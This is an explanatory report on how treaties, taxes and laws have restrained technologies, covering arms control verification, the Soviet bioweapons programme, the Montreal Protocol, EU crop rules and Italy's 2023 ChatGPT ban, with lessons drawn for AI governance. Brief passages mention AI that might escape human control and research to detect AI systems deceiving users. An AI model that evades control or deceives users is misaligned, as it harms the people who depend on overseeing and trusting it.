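The obvious way to cheat was to hide missiles at an unlisted site. Inspectors had no right to go there, so satellites or spies would have had to find it. But a secret missile force needs vehicles, trained crews and flight tests, and any of these might give it away. Violations were also easier to prove because the treaty banned all missiles of this kind, so a single missile was enough evidence. If each side had been allowed 500, inspectors would have had to know the total.

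The right to inspect ended in 2001, as the treaty specified, but the ban had no end date. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. In 2018 American officials said they thought Russia had disguised the missile by splitting its tests between two launchers. They said Russia had fired it over a long distance from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and over a short distance from a mobile one. Together the tests gave Russia a mobile missile with a banned range. Russia replied that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, and that American launchers in Romania could fire banned missiles.

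The United States withdrew from the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty in August 2019. It accused Russia of testing a banned missile, and objected that China, which the treaty did not bind, had built many missiles of the banned type. The treaty had been in force for 31 years, but the restraint lasted only about 20 if Russia began testing the missile around 2008, as American officials believed. American intelligence detected the suspected cheating, but this did not save the treaty, because Russia denied the accusation and the United States had other reasons to leave.

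### No limits since February 2026

The last treaty that limited American and Russian nuclear forces, New START, expired on 5 February 2026. Since 2011 it had allowed each side up to 1,550 deployed warheads on up to 700 missiles and bombers. Inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but promised to respect the limits, according to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026).

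President Vladimir Putin offered to keep to the limits for another year if the United States did the same. President Donald Trump did not take up the offer, because he wanted a treaty that included China. The two sides discussed new talks in February (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). In late September, the Kremlin was still complaining that talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

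On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. Their statement set out no steps towards limits, according to the Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026), and no timetable, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026).

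China has more than 600 warheads, and Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) reports that the United States and Russia have roughly 4,000 each. China has long insisted that the other two make deep cuts first. The powers also disagreed about who should disarm first eighty years ago, when they debated the Baruch Plan. The Arms Control Association noted that Xi did not repeat China's condition in Shenzhen, which might leave a little room for negotiation. But Trump said China had asked him to cut 2,000 warheads in return for stopping its build-up. He told Fox News that the United States needed only about ten, but that large cuts were still "a hard thing" for him.

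### The Biological Weapons Convention

Members of the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 promised never to develop, make or stockpile germs or toxins in types or amounts that had no peaceful justification. The Geneva Protocol of 1925 had prohibited only their use in war. President Richard Nixon had ended the American offensive biological weapons programme in 1969. He gave up little, since the United States had nuclear weapons to deter an attack, and biological weapons were cheap enough for much poorer countries to copy.

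The Biological Weapons Convention provided for no inspections. The Soviet Union opposed them, and Western governments doubted that they would work. A member that suspected another of cheating could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. Whether work is banned also depends on its purpose, which is hard to establish by inspection. The same tanks can grow bacteria for a vaccine or for a weapon, and a laboratory that studies anthrax to protect soldiers needs live anthrax.

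Soon after signing, the Soviet Union expanded its programme. It set up Biopreparat, officially a civilian organisation for drugs and vaccines, whose laboratories worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox as weapons. Ken Alibek, its former deputy head, later estimated that it employed about 30,000 people and the whole programme about 60,000. He said one plant, at Stepnogorsk in Kazakhstan, could make 300 tonnes of anthrax agent in less than a year. His figures rest largely on his own account, but American officials toured the plant in the 1990s and paid to dismantle it.

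The first strong sign of the programme was an accident in the city of Sverdlovsk, where at least 66 people died of anthrax in April 1979. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected a military laboratory, but some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible. Fifteen years later, in 1994, Matthew Meselson and colleagues published a map in *Science* showing that most of the victims had lived or worked in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory.

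Western governments learned the extent of the programme from people who had worked in it. Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989, and Alibek left for the United States in 1992. That year President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the programme had existed and ordered it to end. The violation had lasted about 17 years, from the day the convention came into force, and had involved tens of thousands of people.

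Alibek said he and his colleagues had assumed the Americans were cheating too. They were wrong, but without inspections the United States had no good way to prove it. Members later spent years negotiating an inspection system, yet the convention still has no inspectors. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that inspections would miss cheating while exposing the secrets of its drug companies and its own defensive research.

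### What the leading powers gave up

Treaties have restrained countries without nuclear weapons much more than those that led the nuclear arms race. Summerscales notes that the world had built well over 50,000 nuclear weapons by the mid-1980s, when the test ban and the Non-Proliferation Treaty were already in force. The INF Treaty removed only a few per cent of the American and Soviet arsenals. Those stockpiles are now far smaller, but the end of the Cold War probably did as much to shrink them as any treaty.

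Limits also shifted effort towards whatever they left out. In 1972 the United States and the Soviet Union froze their numbers of long-range missile launchers, which they could count by satellite. They could not count the warheads inside each missile this way, and both countries kept fitting several to one missile, so warhead numbers rose steeply during the freeze.

The best example of the leading countries holding back a technology is the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. It limited the United States and the Soviet Union to two small missile defence sites each, later reduced to one, and lasted until the United States withdrew in 2002. Missile defences were expensive and unreliable at the time, so neither side gave up a proven advantage. But the treaty survived a serious violation. In 1983 American satellites photographed a huge illegal radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, and in 1989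 the Soviet Union admitted the breach and took the radar down. Satellite images were less useful for detecting biological weapons. In the same years, the Soviet organisation Biopreparat was growing anthrax in buildings that looked like drug factories from above.

### Whether AI is more like missiles or bacteria

Large data centres make AI look more like missiles than biological weapons, because they take many months to build, draw as much power as a city and contain chips that few companies can make. Proposals for AI treaties therefore often start with chips. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear technology. In one of them, Mauricio Baker argues that verifying an AI treaty might become no harder than successfully verifying nuclear treaties has been, if governments concentrate on chips and develop the methods in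 advance.

Satellite images can show where a data centre is, but not whether its chips are training a new model or answering customers. Vaccine plants pose a similar problem, because the same equipment can be used to make biological weapons. Chips also give off no radiation, so a hidden store of them is harder to detect than a store of uranium. Developers can train and test a model without anything visible happening outside, whereas a missile flight test can be observed from a distance.

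Software poses an even harder problem for inspectors. Anyone who obtains a trained model's file can copy it at almost no cost and run it on far fewer chips than the training took. Limiting new training runs by agreement would therefore be much easier than recalling a model that has already spread.

The civilian value of AI mostly makes restraint harder, because a strict limit would restrict hospitals and businesses as well as armies, and inspections might expose trade secrets. But nuclear power had civilian value too, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty used it as an incentive, so countries accepted inspectors partly because they wanted reactors. A similar exchange might work for AI with countries that want access to the best systems, though it would give less incentive to the two or three countries that build them.

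Supporters of the nuclear comparison say it shows that governments can control a valuable technology. *Can a technology really be stopped?*, from If Anyone Builds It, the website of a book by the AI researchers Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, points out that no private company may enrich uranium without government oversight, however useful cheap energy would be. Yudkowsky and Soares think the main obstacle with AI is that people do not yet understand the danger. With better verification, governments could safely allow more kinds of AI work to continue during a halt. *Cold War to Code War*, by the campaign group ControlAI, cites the arms agreements of the 1970s as evidence that bitter rivals can cooperate.

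Critics of the comparison between nuclear weapons and AI argue that nuclear weapons are a narrow military technology that states controlled from the start, while private companies develop AI for almost every part of the economy. They add that people saw what a bomb did to Hiroshima, but governments have no similar shared understanding of AI's risks. Hatz accepts many of these differences but thinks the comparison is still useful, partly because it shows which nuclear policies would fail for AI.

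Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being worth having, which may be the most serious difficulty for a similar treaty on AI. By contrast, once a country can retaliate after any attack, more nuclear weapons add little to its security, so it gives up little by accepting a cap on them. A country that accepted a cap on AI might give up much more than the United States and the Soviet Union did when they capped their missiles. On the other hand, Zaidi and Dafoe consider today's great powers less completely opposed to each other than those two were, and better informed about each other. And if both sides came to believe that the next generation of AI might escape their control, neither would see an advantage in being first.

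## Research redirected by the ban on ozone-depleting chemicals

The 1987 Montreal Protocol restricted one group of chemicals to protect the ozone layer and left companies free to develop others. The industry kept inventing but worked on different products, as the governments had intended. The superpowers often responded to arms treaties in a similar way, by improving weapons that the treaties didn't limit. If nobody can make AI developers stop, governments might still influence what they build.

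### Two theories of steering

The philosopher Nick Bostrom calls this strategy differential technological development. In a 2019 definition quoted in the introductory article *Differential technological development*, he proposes to "retard the development of dangerous and harmful technologies" and accelerate beneficial ones, especially those that reduce the risks from other technologies. Even if people eventually develop everything feasible, as those who call the effort futile argue, the order of inventions would still matter. For example, a vaccine developed before an outbreak can save people who would otherwise die before one was ready.

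Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues (2022), in *Differential technology development*, recommend advancing three kinds of technology ahead of a risky one:

- safety technologies, which make the risky technology itself less dangerous
- defensive technologies, which limit the harm it does
- substitutes, which offer similar benefits at lower risk, as wind power does for coal

The strategy works only if someone can predict what a technology will do and influence when it arrives. Sandbrink and colleagues find that both are sometimes possible. In the first version of *Differential technology development*, they add that steering can still help late in a harmful technology's spread.

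The economist Daron Acemoglu of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) developed a theory of how such steering might work, called directed technical change, from an idea John Hicks published in 1932. In this theory, companies research whatever they expect to be profitable, which depends on the price a product will fetch, the size of its market and how much they already know about making it. A tax, rule or subsidy that changes the price or market size therefore also changes what companies research.

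In 2012 Acemoglu and three colleagues applied the theory to pollution. Dirty technologies have a head start, so companies keep improving them unless a government steers research towards clean alternatives. If clean and dirty products are close enough substitutes, the government can eventually stop intervening, because companies will prefer the clean technology once it is better.

### From industry opposition to a complete ban

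Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are compounds of carbon, chlorine and fluorine. They are cheap and stable and do not burn, and manufacturers used them in refrigerators, spray cans and foams and to clean microchips. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields people from ultraviolet light.

Companies gave up CFCs first where it cost them almost nothing. The United States banned most CFC sprays from 1978, when pump sprays and roll-on deodorants already existed. Industry blocked a 1980 proposal by the US Environmental Protection Agency to freeze other uses. According to *Induced Innovation and International Environmental Agreements* (Dugoua, 2023), some manufacturers began researching chemical substitutes in the late 1970s but stopped around 1981. They expected the substitutes to cost two to five times as much as CFCs and saw no regulation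 coming that would make anyone buy them.

*The Business of Ozone Layer Protection* (Falkner, 2005) describes how large producers such as DuPont in the United States and ICI in Britain first opposed a binding international agreement and later supported one. DuPont endorsed international limits in 1986. The next year, governments meeting in Montreal agreed to cut CFCs by half, and tightened the treaty twice in the following five years.

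| Agreement | CFC limit for richer countries | Other changes |
|---|---|---|
| Montreal, 1987 | Half of the 1986 level by 1998 | Freeze on halons, used in fire extinguishers |
| London, 1990 | Phase-out by 2000 | More chemicals added, and a fund for poorer countries |
| Copenhagen, 1992 | Phase-out by 1996 | Limits on some of the first substitutes |

The Montreal Protocol also discouraged companies from moving production to countries that had not joined, because those countries would lose customers in member countries. Members had to stop importing the listed chemicals from non-members, and later products that contained them, such as refrigerators. Members also threatened to ban imports from non-members of goods that were made with CFCs but did not contain them, which could have included electronics.

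Poorer countries had ten extra years to comply, but China and India stayed out at first because substitutes were expensive. In London, richer countries agreed to pay the extra costs through a Multilateral Fund, which would have up to $240 million for its first three years if China and India both joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The fund has since received more than $4 billion. In 1999 it agreed to pay China $150 million to close its CFC plants.

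Within a decade of the Montreal agreement, CFC production and consumption had fallen by more than 80%, according to Dugoua's calculations from UN data. Every UN member state eventually joined. But smugglers sold CFCs in the 1990s, and in 2018 American scientists and their colleagues reported in *Nature* that emissions of one banned compound, CFC-11, had been rising since about 2012. Another team traced at least 40 to 60% of the increase to eastern China. Emissions had fallen again by 2019, after the findings became public and the Chinese authorities acted.

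The substitutes caused problems of their own. Seidel, Ye and Andersen (2015), in *Technological Change in the Production Sector Under the Montreal Protocol*, trace industry's move from CFCs to hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), which do less damage to ozone, and then to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which contain no chlorine but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 governments had to amend the treaty again to reduce HFCs.

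### Whether the treaty caused the research

Dugoua tested whether the agreement led companies and scientists to work on substitutes. She listed 14 molecules that experts considered the best candidates to replace CFCs and searched for their names in American patents and scientific articles. She found 3,270 patents and 1,926 articles, few of them from before 1987.

Chemical research might have been growing anyway, so she needed a comparison group. She started with chemicals that American law lists as hazardous air pollutants, such as benzene and formaldehyde. Many have industrial uses similar to those of CFC substitutes, but they have nothing to do with the ozone layer. She chose the 28 whose numbers had followed the trend most similar to that of the substitutes before 1987. Like the economists who studied American stem cell research, she then measured how far the two groups diverged.

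Between 1988 and 1992, each substitute appeared in about 21 more patents a year than expected from the comparison group, an increase of almost 400% over the pre-treaty average of 5.4. For articles, the increase was more than 500%.

These figures exaggerate the number of separate inventions, because nearly 40% of the patents mention more than one substitute and are counted once for each. Dugoua therefore made a second estimate that counted each patent only once. She compared the total with an average of pollutants, weighted to match the substitutes' record before the treaty, and found increases of about 135% for patents and 177% for articles. Even these lower, safer figures mean that research more than doubled.

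The timing also supports her conclusion. The number of patents was flat until 1987 and rose clearly above the comparison group in 1989. The number of articles did the same in 1990, or in 1992 by the more cautious method. This delay is plausible if companies started work after the agreement and needed time to produce results.

The treaty's effect is harder to separate from that of everything else that happened after 1987. The estimate includes the effects of the 1990 and 1992 amendments and of the national laws that implemented them. In March 1988 scientists also established that CFCs had caused the Antarctic ozone hole, and this finding might have turned customers against CFCs. Dugoua checked this by looking at six substitutes with only industrial uses, which consumers would not notice. Patents on almost all of them rose sharply too. Consumer pressure is therefore unlikely to have been the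 main cause, but companies may have expected the United States to restrict CFCs even without a treaty.

### DuPont's head start

The best-known rival explanation is that the substitutes were almost ready. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein wrote in 2007 that American manufacturers had already begun moving to safe alternatives, so the treaty was largely in their interest. DuPont made about half of America's CFCs in 1986, but they brought in only 2.2% of its revenue. It could afford to lose that business, and it had the research staff to compete in the market for substitutes. Falkner describes a global race among producers for that market.

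Dugoua found that monthly patenting of substitutes rose gradually after the treaty, which suggests that companies had not been hiding finished ones. If they had, they should have rushed to patent them before a competitor did, as soon as the treaty created a market. Within weeks of the treaty, DuPont and another large producer, Allied, did file some patents that later inventors cited often, so they probably had a lead in a few areas. But most of the two companies' patents came after 1989. Of the 566 companies that patented work on substitutes after 1987, 87% had never done so before, and these newcomers produced 43% of the patents.

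Chemists had known for decades about many of the molecules that could replace CFCs, and companies were already producing one, HCFC-22, on a large scale. Nobody had to discover a new kind of compound. But industry was not ready to give up CFCs, because companies still had to test whether the other substitutes were poisonous, learn to make them cheaply and redesign equipment to use them.

DuPont's hope of profit fits the theory of directed technical change well. Few customers would have paid several times more for a substitute while CFCs were legal and cheap. The treaty made the investment worthwhile by promising a market and binding DuPont's competitors too.

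This also helps explain how governments could agree on a complete ban in 1990 after failing to in 1987. The economist Scott Barrett had argued that countries join environmental treaties in large numbers only when compliance is cheap, in which case the treaty changes little. Dugoua replies that a treaty can make compliance cheaper. The 1987 target was modest but binding, so companies worked on ways to meet it. As the expected cost of replacing CFCs fell, governments could agree to tighter limits.

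### Fuel prices and car patents

The ozone treaty is only one case, and its success might have been unusual. *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change* (Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues, 2016) tested the theory on 3,412 companies and individual inventors that patented car technology. It classed patents on electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean and patents on combustion engines as dirty. Fuel taxes changed differently across countries, so a company that sold mainly in Germany faced different fuel prices from one that sold mainly in the United States. The paper estimated each company's exposure to these prices from the countries where it had patented before 1986, and followed its inventions from 1986 to 2005.

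A 10% higher fuel price went with about 10% more clean patents and 6% fewer dirty ones. A 10% higher fuel tax went with about 4% more clean patents and 2% fewer dirty ones. The chemical industry seems to have responded less strongly to cost. In 1983, analysts predicted that a cap on CFCs would raise CFC prices by 500 to 1,000%. By Dugoua's lower estimate, each 1% of that expected rise brought 0.14 to 0.27% more patents.

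Companies also tended to keep researching what they already knew. A company with a 10% larger stock of dirty patents produced about 5.6% more new dirty patents, but only 1.4% more clean ones. Nearby research by other companies had a similar influence. Aghion and colleagues used these estimates to project when clean technology would catch up. With fuel prices at their 2005 level, the world's stock of clean patents would overtake the dirty stock only well after 2030. A permanent 40% price rise would bring this forward to 2020. They regard the projection as a rough exploration, but it illustrates why early action is valuable, since experience in dirty technology holds clean research back at first and experience in clean technology later speeds it up.

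Government research subsidies had no detectable effect on clean patents, but they were associated with more "grey" patents, which make combustion engines more efficient. Most of the subsidies were for efficiency, so they may have worked as intended. But more efficient engines also make conventional cars more attractive, so the effect on total emissions is uncertain.

Competition between companies can speed up research into whatever their customers value, so it need not push research in a harmful direction. The lecture *Green Innovation* (Hémous, 2024) cites work by Philippe Aghion, Roland Bénabou, Ralf Martin and Alexandra Roulet, who found that car companies whose customers cared more about the environment produced more clean inventions, especially where competition was strong.

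### Paying for safer AI

Governments and donors now try to steer AI research mainly with grants. Britain's AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for research on keeping advanced AI systems under human control. By February 2026 the total had grown to £27 million, after OpenAI and Microsoft joined the funders. Open Philanthropy, a large American funder since renamed Coefficient Giving, offered about $40 million for technical safety research in early 2025. In October 2025 the OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls OpenAI, committed $25 billion to health and to what it calls AI resilience. The foundation did not say how it would divide the money or when it would spend it.

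Apart from that last promise, these sums are small. Open Philanthropy's $40 million equals about half an hour of the $725 billion in capital spending that four technology companies planned for 2026, though only part of that spending is for AI research. AI companies also fund their own safety research, so grants matter most for work that no company expects to profit from.

But companies paid for research on CFC substitutes themselves, because they would soon be unable to sell CFCs. Dugoua knew of no programme that subsidised this research. The equivalent for AI would be a rule that kept a system off the market until its developer showed it was safe, or that made the developer pay for any harm the system caused. Either would give companies a commercial reason to spend more of their own money on safety.

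### Steering AI towards assisting workers

Acemoglu has applied his theory to AI's effect on jobs. In a 2023 policy memo, he and his MIT colleagues David Autor and Simon Johnson argued that companies invest too much in replacing workers and too little in tools that make workers more capable. Such a tool might help a nurse to make a decision that now requires a doctor. They proposed:

- taxing labour and capital more equally
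- paying for research on technology that complements workers
- giving workers a say in how employers use AI
- building up expertise within government to judge AI products before public services adopt them

The tax proposal most resembles a fuel tax. Acemoglu, Andrea Manera and Pascual Restrepo estimated in 2020 that the United States taxed labour at an effective rate of 25.5 to 33.5%, but equipment and software at about 5% after the 2017 tax reform. An employer could therefore save money by automating a job even if the machine was slightly worse at it.

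These measures would mainly affect adoption and product design. They would not necessarily slow frontier research, because a company can use the same model to build a tool that assists nurses and one that replaces them. If the most capable systems advanced as fast as before, someone worried about unemployment might still consider the policy a success, but someone worried about losing control of those systems would not.

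### The missing substitute

The comparison with CFCs is weakest on substitutes. People who buy a refrigerator want cold food and do not care which gas cools it. AI customers pay for a system's ability to reason, write software and act without supervision. Those abilities also make the system dangerous if people misuse it or lose control of it, so a safer system without them would be a poor replacement.

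Partial substitutes exist. A model that predicts protein shapes can help develop drugs but cannot run a company's computers. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio wants to go further with Scientist AI, a system that would estimate how likely a claim is to be true but would not pursue goals of its own. In June 2025 he launched a nonprofit, LawZero, to develop it with about $30 million from donors. Even if the design works, customers may prefer systems that carry out tasks for them, and other developers might turn a reliable predictor into such a system by adding software around it. The leading companies also have years of experience with their present methods, an advantage like the one that kept car makers working on combustion engines.

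Safety research can also speed up the technology it is supposed to make safer. In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind published a way to train AI systems on human judgements of their behaviour. Christiano saw it as a step towards systems that do what people want. OpenAI later used the technique to turn a text predictor into ChatGPT, whose success drew enormous investment into AI. Christiano has since argued that companies would soon have found something similar anyway. But like the grey car patents, the technique removed some of a product's faults and so helped to sell more of it.

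Some kinds of safety research overlap with capabilities research more than others. *Safetywashing*, a 2024 paper by Richard Ren and colleagues, compared models' scores on safety tests with their general capability. On many of the tests, more capable models scored better simply because they were more capable. Money spent on raising those scores could therefore pay for ordinary AI progress. A funder who wants to favour safety would do better to support advances that companies would not get from their next model anyway, such as ways to detect when a system is deceiving its users. Even this work could speed adoption by making customers trust AI more, but it could also make rival companies more willing to slow down, as in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

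## Adoption slowed by law for modified crops and AI in Europe

A government that cannot control research may still be able to control what people do with the results. The European Union (EU) has tried this with genetically modified crops and AI, both of which American companies brought to market first. It has kept modified crops off almost all of its farmland for more than 25 years, but it postponed its main rules on the use of AI six days before they were due to apply.

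### The halt to new modified crops

A genetically modified crop contains genes that scientists have changed in the laboratory, usually so that the plant survives weedkiller or makes its own insecticide. American farmers began planting such crops on a large scale in 1996. The EU also approved a few. It allowed imports of a weedkiller-resistant soybean in 1996, and in 1998 it let farmers grow MON 810, an insect-resistant maize from the American company Monsanto.

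Many Europeans did not want food made from modified crops. In March 1996, after years of saying that beef was safe, the British government admitted that people had probably caught a fatal brain disease from infected beef, so the public had little trust in official promises about food safety. By 1999 large supermarket chains were removing modified ingredients from their own-brand products.

After October 1998 the EU approved no new modified crops for more than five years. National governments voted on disputed applications, and in June 1999 Denmark, France, Greece, Italy and Luxembourg declared they would block approvals until the EU had rules for labelling and tracing modified food. Together they held 30 of the 87 votes, and 26 were enough to block a decision. The European Commission, the EU's executive, could have approved crops when governments were deadlocked, but it chose not to. No law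 established the halt. Once the labelling rules were in place, the Commission ended it in May 2004 by approving imports of a modified sweetcorn.

The United States, Canada and Argentina, which all export modified crops, had complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO) in 2003. A WTO panel ruled in 2006 that the halt had caused undue delay in approving 24 of the 27 products it examined. It also found that six countries had banned approved crops without an adequate risk assessment. The panel did not decide whether modified crops were safe. Approvals had already resumed by then, so the ruling changed little, and several countries kept their own bans. In 2009 EU governments voted by a large majority against making Austria and Hungary lift theirs.

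In 2015 the EU stopped trying to impose a single policy on cultivation and issued a directive that let each country ban an approved modified crop for reasons such as land use, farm policy or economic effects. By October of that year, 17 countries had opted out, along with Wallonia in Belgium and three of the four parts of the United Kingdom, then an EU member. Countries did not need evidence of danger to impose these bans. The biologists' restrictions on recombinant DNA lost their justification when the hazard began to look small, but an objection to how a crop changes farming can persist even if studies find the crop safe.

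### What Europe planted and what it imported

The difference in planting is large. The International Service for the Acquisition of Agri-biotech Applications, which promotes modified crops, estimated the planted areas for 2019, and the US Department of Agriculture surveyed the American shares.

| 2019 | EU | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Area of modified crops | About 112,000 hectares | 71.5 million hectares |
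| Modified share of maize | About 1% | 92% |
| Modified share of soybeans | None | 94% |

All of the modified crops grown in the EU were MON 810 maize in Spain and Portugal. The United States planted more than 600 times the area, but the difference is due only partly to the law, because European farmers grow little soya or cotton and the insect that MON 810 resists is a serious pest only in some regions.

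Comparisons within Europe are more useful. In Spain, where the maize was legal and the pest was severe, farmers planted it on about a third of their maize land. French farmers planted about 22,000 hectares in 2007, more than four times the area of the year before. France banned it in early 2008, and the area fell to zero. Demand had been growing before the ban, so the law caused at least part of the difference between Europe and America.

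Europe kept importing modified crops because its farms depend on foreign animal feed. The EU buys about 30 million tonnes of soybeans and soya meal a year, mostly from countries such as Brazil, Argentina and the United States, where nearly all soya is modified. Sellers must label modified feed, but not the meat, milk or eggs of animals that ate it. American maize growers, though, lost most of their European sales, worth about $300 million a year, because they planted newer varieties that the EU had not approved. European governments therefore restrained their own farmers much more than their consumers, who kept eating food from animals fed on modified crops.

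### Research that left Europe

European governments never banned research on modified plants, but much of it stopped or moved when companies lost hope of selling the results. The Commission's Joint Research Centre found that applications for field trials fell by about three-quarters between 1998 and 2001. About 60% of the companies in its survey cancelled projects over roughly the same period, often because of unclear rules or an uncertain market. The law was not the only deterrent, since activists also destroyed trial plots, including those of public institutes.

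The German company BASF applied in 1996 to grow a modified potato that produced starch for industry and received approval in 2010, a longer wait than most applicants had. In 2012 it gave up on modified crops for Europe and moved the headquarters of its plant science business to North Carolina. Monsanto announced in 2013 that it would withdraw nearly all its pending applications to grow new crops in the EU.

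Elsewhere the technology spread quickly, and the worldwide area of modified crops rose from under 2 million hectares in 1996 to about 190 million in 2019. But Europe's reluctance slowed some work abroad. In 2004 Monsanto shelved a weedkiller-resistant wheat, partly because North American farmers feared that buyers in Europe and Japan would refuse their harvest. Grain from different farms mixes in silos and ships, so a few fields of modified wheat could have endangered exports of ordinary wheat. A large importer can therefore influence what other countries invent and grow if exporters cannot easily separate the goods it buys from those they sell elsewhere.

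### The 2026 law on gene-edited plants

Gene editing changed the argument over modified crops, because breeders can use it to make small changes that might also have arisen naturally. In 2018 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the existing rules on modified organisms covered plants edited with newer tools such as CRISPR. The European Commission argues that the rules should change because the EU wrote them in 2001, before these techniques existed, and breeders can now work more precisely.

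According to The Brussels Times' *New EU genomic plant law provides for stricter labels*, the new law divides the plants into two groups. Plants with few, simple changes that conventional breeding could have produced will count as ordinary plants once officials have verified them. Plants with larger or more complex changes will still need a risk assessment and approval, and each country may still ban their cultivation. Plants that tolerate weedkillers or make insecticides cannot qualify for the first group, so the law does little for the kinds of crop that dominate American fields.

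The European Parliament adopted the law in June 2026 by 431 votes to 201, with 29 abstentions, according to FoodIngredientsFirst's *NGT update* (2026). Seed companies and food manufacturers supported it. Organic farming groups objected that patents on the new plants would give a few companies control over seeds, and their president, Jan Plagge, called the promised benefits "pure speculation". Parliament rejected amendments to limit the patents, but the Commission has promised a study of the patents' effects within a year of the law entering into force.

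A commentary in Verfassungsblog's *New Genomic Techniques in Food and Feed* (2026) calls the law the most radical change to the EU's rules on modified organisms in three decades and describes the old rules as "investment-choking". According to the European Commission, the law entered into force on 16 July 2026 but will apply only from 17 July 2028, and the old rules still cover gene-edited plants until then. By then, ten years will have passed since the court's ruling and almost thirty since the first halt.

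### Italy's month without ChatGPT

Europe's first well-known restriction on the use of a modern AI system was much shorter. On 30 March 2023 Italy's data protection authority, the Garante, ordered OpenAI to stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. ChatGPT had been public for four months. The Garante gave four main grounds:

- OpenAI did not tell people that it was collecting their data.
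- It had no legal basis for collecting personal data on a huge scale to train its models.
- ChatGPT sometimes produced false information about real people.
- Nothing stopped children under 13 from using it, although OpenAI's own terms excluded them.

OpenAI responded by cutting off users in Italy and refunding subscribers. It restored the service four weeks later, on 28 April, after meeting most of the Garante's conditions. It had explained publicly how it used personal data in training, added an age question, and given people ways to object and to ask for false information about them to be deleted. The Garante let OpenAI claim a "legitimate interest" in training on personal data, a legal basis that can replace consent under European privacy law. The Garante also required a plan for a stronger age check.

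None of these conditions forced OpenAI to withdraw or retrain a model. The complaint was partly about how the company had built ChatGPT, but the settlement mostly changed how it offered the service. Unlike Monsanto with its wheat, OpenAI could cut off one country without affecting customers elsewhere, so an order from a single government gave it little reason to change its research.

### How the ban affected programmers

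Because the ban was sudden and affected only Italy, economists could use it to measure the effect on programmers' output. In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared more than 8,000 Italian, Austrian and French users of GitHub, a website for storing and sharing code. They reported that Italian output fell by about 50% in the first two working days after the ban, then recovered.

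That figure measures only the fall in the likelihood that a user released a finished version of a program on a given day. That likelihood was normally about 2.4%. The figure applies only to users who listed an employer or other organisation on their profiles. The same users showed no clear change on three broader measures of activity, and users without an affiliation showed no clear change on any measure.

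A year later, the two economists replaced this paper with a larger one, *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (Kreitmeir and Raschky, 2024). It adds Spain to the comparison and covers more than 36,000 users over the four working days before the ban and the four after it. Overall, Italian output did not fall significantly, although Italians became less likely to close "issues", which are bug reports and other programming tasks. Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to be active in the first two working days after the ban, and project owners accepted more of their proposed changes. After a correction for testing many outcomes, the evidence of extra activity is fairly weak, but the evidence that more changes were accepted is stronger.

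Beginners may have been wasting time on wrong answers from ChatGPT, which was much less reliable in 2023 than today's systems, or it may have distracted them. The data cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025) studied the whole ban in *Beyond Code* and reached a different conclusion. They followed 88,022 GitHub users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban until four weeks after it. They found that losing ChatGPT reduced programmers' productivity by 6.4%, measured by the projects they started and the code they contributed. It also reduced their use of new programming languages by 8.4%. When the service returned, programmers reviewed and discussed each other's code 9.6% more.

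Bonabi and colleagues attribute the difference mainly to the length of the studies, since four days are too short to capture much of a programming project. That is a plausible explanation for the average effect, but it does not fully explain why they found the largest productivity losses among beginners, who seemed to improve in the shorter study. Unrelated differences between countries are also more likely to affect results over a longer period. The best estimate is probably a modest loss over the month, and certainly not a halving of Italian programmers' output.

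Many Italians also looked for ways around the ban. On the first working day, Google searches for virtual private networks (VPNs), which can make a user appear to be in another country, rose by 52 points on a 100-point scale. They averaged about 21 points higher over the week. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose by more than 9%. Kreitmeir and Raschky could not measure actual VPN use, and many employers prohibit such tools on work computers. Programmers could also keep using GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built on OpenAI's technology. The studies therefore measure the effect of losing one product, and a ban on all such tools would presumably have done more harm.

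### What the AI Act asks of users

Italy's order relied on a privacy law that predated ChatGPT. The EU has since passed a law specifically for AI, the AI Act, which has been in force since August 2024 and attaches the heaviest duties to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that help select job applicants, grade students, assess credit or guide the police, as well as AI that performs a safety function in products such as medical devices. The developer of a high-risk system must test and document it before selling it. An organisation that uses the system, which the Act calls a deployer, also has duties.

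Suppose a company wants to use a program that ranks job applicants. Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, which reproduces the deployers' duties, it would have to:

- follow the developer's instructions
- put a trained person with real authority in charge of overseeing the program
- make sure that any data it feeds in are relevant and representative
- keep the program's automatic records for at least six months
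- tell applicants that it is using the program
- inform workers and their representatives beforehand if the program will affect them

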